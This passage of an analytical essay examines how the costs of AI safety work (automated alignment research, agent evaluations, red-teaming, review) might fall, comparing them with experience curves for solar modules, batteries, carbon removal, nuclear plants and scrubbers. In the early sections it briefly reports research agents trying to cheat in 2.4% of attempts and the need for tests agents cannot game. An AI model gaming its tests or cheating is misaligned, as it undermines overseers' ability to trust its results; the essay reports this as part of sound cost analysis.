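The cheap research may also have come with an alignment tax, a loss in the model's general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were too small to detect losses of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Those losses could be partly chance.

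Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. On an automated audit, the improved model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That figure appears to refer to the amount of training data, since Anthropic gives no cost in dollars. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the audit that judged it, while Anthropic's usual training has to serve many other purposes.

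All these experiments had a score that the agents could raise. Research on speeding up model training has one too. The Decoder describes a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. METR calls the estimate very uncertain. Much safety research has no such score, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

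### Why longer tests cost more

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing the best available model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Across all the models they studied, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or rose. These benchmarks test capability, but safety evaluators pay for the same kind of computation. The estimates leave out long tests of agents, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

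Published costs for testing AI agents vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single pass through GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model, and that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the software around the model.

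Longer tasks cost more partly because of how agents work. At each step, the agent sends the model the whole history of the task so far. If every step adds k tokens to the history, the model reads k tokens at step one, 2k at step two, and so on. Over n steps it reads

k · n(n + 1)/2

tokens, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. If an agent works at a steady pace for three hours, the hours should cost in the ratio 1:3:5. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, measured something close to this when they gave 15 models 77 tasks with a limit of three hours each.

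| Hour | Share of cost predicted by the formula | Share of actual spending | Share of solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 18% | 58% |
| Second | 33% | 31% | 21% |
| Third | 56% | 51% | 21% |

The actual shares are a little flatter, perhaps because the cost of writing grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Li and colleagues also used list prices without the discount companies give when a model rereads the same text, so the later hours look more expensive than they are. A full run cost from about $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra.

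A tester who stopped every run after an hour would save about four-fifths of the money but miss 42% of the solutions. In a safety test, the missed solutions could be completed cyberattacks. Failures, which are the reassuring result when the task is dangerous, also cost more than successes, because a model that can't do a task keeps trying until time runs out. GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost an average of $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task.

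The trend looks better when measured against the cost of human labor. Redwood Research argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that it has stayed at roughly 3% of what a person would charge for the same work. Testing a model on an hour's worth of human work may therefore cost no more than before. But evaluators have to pay for more hours of work with each generation, because short tasks no longer show the limits of the best models.

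### Building the tests

Testing AI systems requires people to write tasks and, in many tests, to find out how long the tasks take humans. METR measures AI systems by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete in half of attempts. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of METR's original study wrote that the organisation had spent over $150,000 on timing people, plus more on infrastructure and bounties. The comment also said that METR had made about as few tasks as it could because good ones are very expensive.

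Estimates based on fewer tasks are less precise. METR (2026) later expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Timing three people on each would take at least 744 hours, or about $74,000 at $100 an hour. Timing the same number of 40-hour tasks would cost five times as much. METR reported that by February 2026 the best models were already close to exhausting the larger collection.

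Some of this work may become cheaper. Li and colleagues made 30 of their tasks semi-automatically by running a working scientific or engineering program under different settings and asking the agent to reproduce its behaviour from examples. The original program supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write them by hand. The method suits tasks with a checkable output, but it seems harder to use for testing whether a model is hiding its intentions. Other researchers try to predict an agent's score from a subset of the tasks. That saves money on comparing agents but may miss a rare dangerous ability that only a few tasks would reveal.

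### Red-teaming and review

Expert red-teaming costs more as safeguards improve. Testers spent about 1,736 paid hours finding one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's production classifier system. If the next version were half as vulnerable, they would need about 3,500 hours to find one, on average. Finding ten, to compare systems more reliably, would take 35,000 hours, or $3.5 million at $100 an hour. The developer would have to pay for testing again after any major change to the system.

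Automated attacks can replace some hours of human testing, but developers still pay people with rare skills to test the strongest systems, and the price of those skills doesn't fall when chips get cheaper.

Reviewing flagged conversations is different because its cost grows with use. Suppose a service handles 10 billion exchanges a year and flags 0.05% of them, and a person spends a minute on each flagged exchange. That is about 83,000 hours of work, or $2 million at $24 an hour. A classifier with half as many false alarms would nearly halve the bill if most of the flags were false. A model that handled the easier half of the reviews would also nearly halve it, provided its mistakes didn't create more work later.

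Agents that do research also need supervision. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed and tested neural networks over about ten weeks. During active periods, a researcher spent one to two hours a day watching for failures, in addition to intervening occasionally. The paper does not claim that the arrangement was cheaper than a human researcher.

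### Spending totals

Public totals for safety spending are a poor substitute for unit costs. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling very capable systems. Adding such figures together would mix testing with research and one-off announcements with yearly budgets, and would leave out most of what developers spend on their own staff and computation.

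The shares that developers promise to safety work are no more reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning systems smarter than people. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received that much. Even an audited share would depend on what counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

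Spending is also an input, so it doesn't measure what the research produced. At $150 an hour, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours of a researcher's time. At April's rate of $22 an hour, it buys about 45,000 agent-hours. A developer could halve its research budget and still run more experiments, or double it and learn nothing useful.

### Turbines and installation

Searching for training methods and rerunning an old test look most like turbines, because both consist largely of computation, and the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Expert red-teaming, timing people on tasks and supervising agents look more like installation, because they consist of paid human hours. The cost of testing the newest models is rising. More capable models may be cheaper per task but harder to test, much as bigger turbines are harder to install.

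Suppose an agent works around the clock at $4 an hour, and a researcher who earns $150 an hour spends an hour and a half a day supervising it. The agent costs $96 a day and the supervision $225, for a total of $321. If the agent became ten times cheaper, the total would fall by only 27%, to about $235. If instead the researcher could supervise ten agents in the same hour and a half, the cost per agent would fall by 63%, to about $119, even at the same computing price. That would require agents that fail less often or failures that are easier to notice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of their attempts.

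## Why solar power and batteries got cheaper

Solar modules and batteries got cheaper fairly steadily for decades. An experience curve shows only how fast their prices fell, and it would fit equally well whether the savings came from laboratory research, larger factories or practice on the production line.

Several things probably helped make solar power cheaper. Researchers in universities, government laboratories and companies developed cells that turn more sunlight into electricity. Larger factories spread the cost of equipment over more modules. Workers and managers who made the same product every day wasted less of it, an effect called learning by doing. Inputs such as silicon became cheaper. Solar firms also borrowed from other industries. Chipmakers, for example, already knew how to grow silicon crystals and slice them into thin wafers, and until the mid-2000s solar firms mostly bought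 wafers that chipmakers had rejected. These causes are hard to separate, because a firm with growing sales can afford both a bigger factory and more research.

### Taking a solar module apart

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, started from the module instead of the curve. They wrote its cost per watt as

C = α / (σ · A · η · y) × [A · v · ρ · p + c · A + p₀ · (K/K₀)^(−0.27)]

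The square brackets contain the cost of one wafer's share of a module, in three parts:

- **Silicon:** the wafer's area A, times the thickness of silicon it uses v (including what is lost in sawing), times silicon's density ρ and price p.
- **Other materials:** glass, metal paste and so on, which cost c per unit of area.
- **Factory costs:** labour, electricity and equipment. These cost p₀ per wafer in a factory of reference size K₀ and less in a bigger one. A factory with ten times the output K has factory costs per wafer that are 46% lower.

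The fraction in front converts cost per wafer into cost per watt. It depends on the module's efficiency η (the share of sunlight it turns into electricity) and the yield y (the share of output that isn't faulty). The strength of standard sunlight, σ, and the share of the module that cells cover, α, are treated as constants.

Kavlak and colleagues put values into the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012. The cost per watt fell from $29.07 to $4.08 and then to $1.08, in 2015 dollars. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% and then to 15.2%, and a typical factory's yearly output grew from 1 megawatt to 13 and then to 1,000.

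It is harder to say how much each change contributed, because the variables multiply one another. Suppose a product costs $100 and two improvements would each halve its cost. Either one alone saves $50, but together they save $75, not $100. To divide such a saving, Kavlak and colleagues calculate a representative value for each part of the cost,

C̃ = (C₂ − C₁) / (ln C₂ − ln C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are its values at the start and end of the period. If a variable's change would by itself multiply that part by m, its contribution is C̃ · ln m. In the example, C̃ is about $54, so each halving gets credit for $54 × ln 2, or $37.50, and the two add up to $75.

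For 1980 to 2001, C̃ is $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for factory costs. Better efficiency lowers all three because each wafer produces more watts, so its contribution is (3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) × ln(8/13). That is about $6 per watt, or 24% of the total saving.

The study then assigned each variable to a broader cause. It counted improvements that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line as research, and small improvements that came from repeating routine work as learning by doing. It attributed savings from bigger factories and bulk buying to economies of scale.

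| What changed | Assigned to | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | Research | 24% | 12% |
| Cost of other materials | Half research, half scale | 22% | 14% |
| Silicon price | Other causes, then scale after 2001 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used | Research | 15% | 8% |
| Wafer area | Research | 11% | 16% |
| Factory size | Scale | 8% | 36% |
| Yield | Learning by doing | 7% | 7% |
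| Factory costs at a fixed size | Other causes | −5% | 4% |

Adding up the rows gives approximate totals for each period. The last column is for the whole period.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Scale | 19% | 46% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other causes | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Learning by doing has a small share because Kavlak and colleagues chose to attribute only changes in yield to it. They acknowledge that learning may also have contributed to the changes in wafer area and silicon use. If we moved both entirely from research to learning, research and learning would each account for about 33% of the fall in cost. The total for research and learning together is more reliable than the split between them.

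### Other estimates for solar, and for batteries

Gregory Nemet made a similar breakdown in 2006, for modules from the 1970s to the early 2000s, and also found that learning by doing had a limited effect. But according to Kavlak and colleagues, he attributed 46% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2001 to factory size, while they attribute 8% to it. Nemet treated all costs as depending on factory size, whereas they treated only the costs other than materials that way. He also left out materials other than silicon, which account for 22% of the fall in their estimate. Because the two studies cover the same product and years, the 38-point gap shows how much the results depend on the cost equation.

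Estimates of what made solar power cheaper also depend on the years studied. Kavlak and colleagues chose dates on either side of the silicon shortage of 2005 to 2008. Pillai, who studied 2005 to 2012, found a larger contribution from cheaper silicon, perhaps partly because he started when silicon was scarce.

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) used the same method on the cells inside battery packs. It compared cylindrical cells from the late 1990s with similar ones from the early 2010s, and attributed about 38% of the fall in cost to packing more charge into each cell, 18% to cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode), and 14% to lower non-material costs.

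In their data, a gram of the cathode's active material stored 0.139 ampere-hours in the earlier period and 0.180 in the later one, while its price fell from 8.7 cents to 4 cents. The cost of the active material for one ampere-hour therefore fell from about 63 cents to 22 cents, not counting manufacturing waste. Manufacturers also used less spare material in the negative electrode, which could hold 40% more charge than the positive one in the earlier cells but only 7% more in the later cells.

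Ziegler and colleagues estimate that research, mainly in chemistry and materials science, caused most of the fall in lithium-ion battery costs, and that scale contributed less. The period they studied began about five years after the batteries went on sale. Ziegler said in MIT's *Reasons behind lithium ion batteries rapid cost decline* that research was still the biggest contributor, although some analysts had expected it to matter less by then.

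These breakdowns show what engineers changed, but not why. If a company paid for research because it expected to sell more batteries, both research and demand lowered the cost.

### Why a curve can't separate learning from time

An experience curve can fit well even if costs fall with time regardless of production, as the comparison with Moore's law showed. Nordhaus argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimates of how much learning lowers costs will therefore generally be too high.

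His model needs only two equations. Let μ be the rate at which cost falls and g the rate at which production grows, so that

μ = a + b · g

g = d + ε · μ

Here a is the progress that comes with time, regardless of production, and b is the effect of experience, as in Wright's law. Demand grows at the rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The trouble comes from the second equation, in which production grows faster when costs fall.

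A researcher who fits an experience curve estimates b as μ/g, which includes the effect of a. In the table, d is 0.2 and ε is 1 in every row.

| What lowers cost | a | True b | True learning rate | Fitted learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 0 | 0.36 | 22% | 22% |
| Experience and time | 0.05 | 0.20 | 13% | 22% |
| Time only | 0.1125 | 0 | 0% | 22% |

In all three cases production grows 37% a year and cost falls 11% a year, matching the earlier estimates for solar modules, so the data would look identical. But a government that paid for one extra doubling of cumulative production would lower the cost by 22% in the first case, 13% in the second and 0% in the third.

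Adding a time trend to the calculation rarely solves the problem, because cumulative production is usually almost a time trend itself. When Nordhaus tried it on real products, some estimates of b changed by more than a factor of ten.

### Production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time, researchers need production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, looked for this in American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs determined what the armed forces ordered, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." US defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942.

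Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped sharply, but the hours of work per car kept falling. This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost came with time and how much with experience. The learning rates in the table are calculated from their estimates.

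| Data | Fall that came with time | Fall that came with experience | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 67% | 16% | 14% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 40% | 7% | 4% |
| Contract prices for branches of the War Department | 54% | 46% | 12% | 7% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and its earlier, unpublished version both conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. Allowing for time lowers the learning rate in every row, as Nordhaus's argument predicts, but doesn't eliminate it.

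The estimates for hours of work probably overstate how much experience reduced total cost, because they cover only labour and factories were adding machinery at the time. Most of the series are also for aircraft, which improved unusually fast. The contract prices are weaker evidence, because the effect of experience on them was not statistically distinguishable from zero with a time trend included, and it disappeared when each branch had its own trend.

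Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each product firms had made before the war. Under other plausible assumptions, the share of the fall in costs that came with time could be as high as about 70%. They had no monthly data on research, so "experience" in their results includes any research that grew along with production. The study is good evidence that a surge in demand can lower costs, but it doesn't show whether practice or research lowered them.

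Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas solar and battery makers kept changing theirs. The even split between time and experience may therefore not apply to solar power and batteries.

### How much credit China gets

The answer can also depend on how we count a fall in price. Many people think China is the main reason solar power became cheap, but Baumgärtner and Farmer credit it with only about 0.05% of the total decline. They start with solar electricity becoming about 10,000 times cheaper since 1957. It became 1,000 times cheaper by 2005, before Chinese modules reached the world market in large numbers, and another ten times cheaper after that. Chinese modules now cost about a sixth as much as modules in protected markets such as Japan, so they credit China with about half of the last tenfold fall. They then calculate

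(10/2) / 10,000 = 0.05%

This is close to measuring the fall in price in dollars, which gives almost all the credit to early reductions. Suppose a unit of solar electricity cost $10,000 in 1957, $10 in 2005 and $1 now. Only $9 of the $9,999 fall came after 2005, and China gets credit for about half of that. The first halving, from $10,000 to $5,000, counts as half of the total fall, although solar cells were then used mainly in space.

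An experience curve treats equal percentage falls as equal, which means counting on a logarithmic scale. If China made solar six times cheaper, its share is

ln 6 / ln 10,000 ≈ 19%

A factor of five is closer to Baumgärtner and Farmer's "half" and gives a share of 17%. Either way, the share is roughly a fifth, which is several hundred times their figure.

China's share may be even less than a fifth, because the factor of six applies to modules and the factor of 10,000 to electricity. In 2023 modules cost about $260 per kilowatt, and the rest of a solar plant typically cost $300 to $900 per kilowatt. If the rest cost $600, modules at six times the price would make the plant only 2.5 times as expensive, and China's share would be about 10%. The share would be much larger if the count started in 2006 instead of 1957. Without China, manufacturers elsewhere might have built bigger factories, so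 the gap between Chinese and Japanese prices is an imperfect guide to what modules would cost.

The same choice affects the breakdown by Kavlak and colleagues. About 89% of the fall in cost, measured in dollars, came before 2001, so their totals for the whole period mostly describe the early years. On a logarithmic scale, those years account for 60% of the fall. If we weight the periods before and after 2001 by their logarithmic shares, research's share of the fall drops from 59% to about 54%, and scale's rises from 22% to about 30%.

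### What each cause would mean for policy

Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, worked out how the best climate policy depends on why clean technology gets cheaper. If it gets cheaper with time regardless of policy, a government should cut emissions less now and more later, and a carbon tax is enough. If it gets cheaper through use, the government should subsidise purchases, because early buyers lower the price for later buyers but aren't paid for doing so. In their simulations, the best initial policy was worth $73 more per tonne of carbon dioxide when progress came from use than when it came with time, almost entirely because of this subsidy. If research lowers the cost, the government should subsidise research first and wait to deploy the technology until it is cheaper.

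The evidence suggests that both direct research funding and market-creating policies made solar power and batteries cheaper. Research accounts for most of the fall in costs in the breakdowns, which seems to favour paying for research directly. But companies paid for roughly half of clean energy research, and Kavlak and colleagues argue that policies that created a market for solar encouraged this spending. Adding half of the research share to scale and learning by doing, they estimate that such policies contributed about 60% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. If they counted no private research, the estimate would be roughly a third.

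Both figures rest on the assumption that policy caused all the growth in the market, though some customers would have bought panels without a subsidy. They also leave out the benefits solar firms got free from other industries, which Kavlak and colleagues estimate account for no more than 23% of the fall in cost. A subsidy for solar panels could not have sped up that part.

The right mixture of research, scale and learning by doing also changes as a technology matures. Wagner (2021), in *Cheaper solar PV is key to addressing climate change*, argues for supporting all three together, with more of the money going to scale now that it contributes more. Some sources of savings run out. Solar factories had a yield of 95% by 2012, so they could gain at most another five points, and a factory can't keep growing 75-fold every decade.

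A purchase subsidy can also fail completely if a product's cost doesn't fall as producers gain experience. In the wartime data, the Quartermaster branch, which bought goods such as clothing, saw contract prices rise even as production grew. American firms had made those goods in large quantities long before the war. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend such subsidies only for products whose costs have fallen with experience.

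## Carbon removal, nuclear power and pollution control as comparisons

Solar modules have one of the steepest and longest experience curves of any energy technology, so they may be a poor guide to what AI safeguards will cost. Carbon removal and pollution control are more like safeguards because they exist to prevent harm, and most people wouldn't buy them for their own sake. Nuclear power is also more similar, because plants had to meet safety rules that kept changing during construction. The costs of these technologies fell slowly, stayed about the same or rose.

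### Carbon removal

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. Some companies burn plant matter for energy and capture the emissions, and others filter carbon dioxide directly from the air. Companies can also turn plant matter into a kind of charcoal called biochar, or spread crushed rock that binds carbon dioxide as it weathers.

*Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration* (Meissner, Burke and Taschini, 2026) analyses contracts for 43 million tonnes of long-lasting carbon removal and finds an overall learning rate of 1%. The table gives its results by method, alongside earlier estimates that Meissner and Burke collected for an article comparing carbon removal with solar power.

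| Method | Deals with a known price | Average price per tonne | Learning rate from contracts | Earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | 21 | $329 | About 8% | 3–12% |
| Making rivers and oceans more alkaline | 36 | $1,152 | About 8% | 10% |
| Turning carbon dioxide into solid minerals | 38 | $589 | About 1% | 0.1% |
| Burying or storing plant matter | 1,136 | $595 | Near zero or negative | 5–12% |
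| Direct air capture | 143 | $1,001 | Negative | 5–20% |
| Biochar | 748 | $184 | Negative | 10–20% |
| Spreading crushed rock | 136 | $310 | Strongly negative | 6% |

The earlier estimates mostly come from models and from similar technologies, because companies have removed so little carbon. Forecasters still use such estimates. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues, 2026) assumes learning rates for direct air capture of mostly around 10%, with ranges that include slightly negative values.

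Meissner and colleagues attribute the low rates to limited deployment, a lack of standardisation and expensive financing, rather than to the technologies being mature. Companies need large plants to bring costs down, but few customers will pay for large plants while costs are high. Biochar producers face a different problem, since demand has pushed up the price of the plant matter they use. Bioenergy with capture did better partly because most projects add equipment to existing power plants, so they can operate at a large scale from the start.

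Few organisations want to buy carbon removal at these prices. Microsoft bought 90% of the contracted tonnes, and Meissner and colleagues report that it has since paused new purchases. Meissner and Burke point out that investors in solar power can sell electricity, while the benefits of carbon removal go to society. Solar plants could also use the existing grid, whereas carbon removal needs new pipelines and storage sites. Meissner and Burke suggest that public opinion may matter most, because people generally like solar power but may worry that stored carbon will leak or that removal will become an excuse to keep polluting.

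For AI safeguards, the lack of a private benefit is probably the most important of these differences. A customer who pays for a chat service gains very little when its classifier stops a stranger from making a weapon. Developers gain something, since a disaster could ruin them, but most of the harm would fall on other people.

The learning rates for carbon removal are uncertain because Meissner and colleagues used contract prices, not costs. Suppose a company spends $400 a tonne on its first removals but charges $200 a tonne to attract customers. If its cost later falls to $300 and it charges that amount, its price has risen by half even though its cost has fallen by a quarter. Most of the prices are also for future deliveries, and companies had delivered only 1.2% of the contracted tonnes by the end of 2025.

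Even the 8% for bioenergy with capture is weak evidence. It is based on 21 deals with known prices, which cover only about 6% of the tonnes that companies have contracted for that method. Meissner and colleagues also print a regression that predicts tonnes from price, whereas Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, and they don't specify that their tonnes are cumulative. If they used the size of each deal, the 8% could be a discount for bulk orders rather than learning.

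### Nuclear power in the United States

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115% from the construction costs of 107 American nuclear plants, so the cost per kilowatt rose about 2.15-fold with each doubling of total capacity. At that rate, a plant would cost about ten times as much per kilowatt after three doublings.

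Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four American designs that had passed 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, so an average like this does not hide savings from repetition in those designs. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Industry guidelines for advanced reactors assume instead that costs fall 6% per doubling once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design.

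They attributed 72% of the cost increase for one standard design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government database they used lists causes including new safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, rework and low morale. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, had too little space, or had to wait for other crews.

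Safety rules explain only part of the rising cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30% of the increase to interruptions by inspectors and other safety staff during construction, another 30% to design changes, and the rest to a decline in builders' performance for other reasons.

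The 30% probably understates the total effect of safety requirements, because some of the design changes also had safety goals. A newer reactor, for example, can cool itself in an emergency with less help from operators, but its containment needed a steel shell five times as thick. The containment's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so these shares may not apply to the whole plant.

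Factory production didn't solve the problem either. Builders of the newer reactor used prefabricated sections but still had to weld and wire them on site. At two recent projects, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than the guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

### France, South Korea and the dispute over the data

French reactors built after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as those from 1974, which Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, calls "negative learning by doing". Costs rose even though France had central decision-making, a high degree of standardisation and stable regulation, which American nuclear builders seemed to lack and which Grubler credits for short construction times. The national utility had at first insisted on building each series without changes and saving improvements for the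 next one, but it later accepted more design changes.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) argues that earlier research relied too heavily on the United States and France. It covers construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously.

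Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes that a single South Korean utility designs, builds, owns and operates all the country's reactors. South Korea also started with large imported reactors instead of small experimental ones. The institute suggests that standard designs, a single developer and stable regulation help keep costs down.

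Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the South Korean figures come from the country's utility and have not been independently audited. Lovering and colleagues also used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Suppose two reactors have the same overnight cost of $5 billion, but one takes five years to build and the other ten. If the builder borrows the money evenly over construction at 7%, interest adds roughly $1 billion to the cost of the first reactor and $2 billion to the second.

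In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused different measures, such as trends in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs. The Breakthrough Institute offers the cost data for download, which largely resolves a complaint about secrecy, but the data have not been audited. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* also finds that Japan and South Korea avoided cost increases like America's, but it uses the same utility's figures for South Korea. The decline in South Korean costs is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

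Even if the figures are right, both sides agree that nuclear power has no single learning rate. Koomey and colleagues explain this by comparing plants built on site with products mass-produced in factories. A solar factory in one country can apply lessons from a factory in another, but the construction crews, regulators and suppliers for nuclear plants differ between countries. Koomey and colleagues also argue that, so far, making many copies of a product has lowered costs far more than making each unit bigger.

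### Scrubbers and airbags

Sulphur dioxide scrubbers resemble AI safeguards more than nuclear plants do, because a scrubber's only purpose is protection. It typically sprays a coal plant's exhaust with a limestone mixture that reacts with the sulphur dioxide. The plant's owner pays for the scrubber and uses some of the plant's electricity to run it, while people downwind get the cleaner air. American utilities began to install scrubbers in large numbers after federal law limited sulphur emissions in the 1970s.

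Scrubbers have become cheaper, but more slowly than solar modules. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) reports figures from Lohwasser and Madlener, who used scrubbers as a stand-in for carbon capture because the two processes are similar. They used a two-factor curve,

C = C₁ · x^(−b) · K^(−c)

where x is cumulative production, as before, and K is the accumulated stock of research. The cost falls 7.1% when production doubles and 6.6% when research doubles. If both double, it falls by 1 − 0.929 × 0.934, or about 13%. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* gives no margin of error for these figures, so the even split between practice and research is only approximate.

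Demand for airbags also came largely from regulation, even though they protect the person who buys the car. General Motors offered them as an option in the mid-1970s, but few customers bought them. By the late 1990s, federal rules required front airbags in all new cars. People won't always pay for their own protection, especially when they don't expect to need it.

### Features that go with falling costs

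These cases suggest five features that help a technology get cheaper. Three affect how much a company can learn from each unit: a standard design, factory production and a fixed target. The other two, a private benefit and a legal requirement, affect how many units people buy.

A product gets cheaper slowly if its production rarely doubles, as with neoprene. Carbon removal companies could therefore have a reasonable learning rate and still cut costs slowly because they have too few customers.

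The table scores AI safeguards on the same features as the other technologies. The scores are rough judgements.

| Technology | Standard design | Factory production | Benefit to the buyer | Fixed target | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but often subsidised |
| Airbags | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Scrubbers | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | Yes |
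| Carbon removal | Varies by method | Varies by method | Little | Yes | Rarely |
| US nuclear plants | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI classifiers | Partly | Yes | Some | No | Loosely |
| Safety training | Partly | Mostly | Some | No | Loosely |
| Expert testing | No | No | Some | No | Loosely |

Among AI safety measures, classifiers are the most like a factory product, because developers can copy one at almost no cost and run it on mass-produced chips. Several large developers use classifier cascades, but each builds its own.

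Safety training also consists largely of computation, and developers can reuse published methods. But they have to repeat the training for every new model, and a method that suits one model may damage another. The benefit to customers depends on what the training teaches, since they value a model that follows instructions more than one that refuses requests.

Expert testing of AI systems most resembles building a nuclear plant, because it depends on scarce skilled workers and every new system is a somewhat different job. Automated attacks could replace some of this work, much as prefabrication moved some nuclear construction into factories, though nuclear builders found that prefabricated sections didn't eliminate the work on site.

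The AI safeguards all have changing targets, because attackers look for ways around the safeguards and more capable models create new dangers. By contrast, a scrubber that removes 95% of the sulphur this year will remove about the same share next year. The rules for nuclear plants have also changed, but developers can retrain a classifier much more quickly than builders can redesign a half-finished reactor.

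The law also supports safeguards less than it supported scrubbers. Some laws require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't set the share of attacks a classifier must stop. A developer can therefore comply with a weaker classifier than its competitors use. A sulphur limit gave utilities a number to meet, and scrubber makers could try to help them meet it more cheaply.

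These features are only a rough guide, because they come from a few cases and no single feature determines whether costs fall. American nuclear plants became far more expensive even though people wanted the electricity they sold. Scrubbers gave their buyers almost no direct benefit but still became cheaper. The cost of classifiers is probably more likely to fall than the cost of expert testing, because classifier production is easier to repeat, but we can't estimate a learning rate for either from these comparisons.

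## Whether using safeguards makes them cheaper

Subsidies for early solar buyers make sense if their purchases lower the price for later buyers. A similar argument for subsidising AI safeguards has five premises:

1. Developers can measure the unit cost of a safeguard.
2. That cost is falling.
3. It is falling because people use the safeguard.
4. It will keep falling as models become more capable.
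5. Developers will adopt safeguards once they are cheap.

If all five are true, a government that pays for safeguards today makes safety cheaper for everyone later.

Nobody seems to have argued for all five together, but Rinehart comes close. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought people mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that each correction makes the next one easier. Rinehart thinks AI developers are learning this way, though he isn't sure they can learn as fast as capabilities grow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* expresses doubt that they are learning that fast.

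### One company's falling cost

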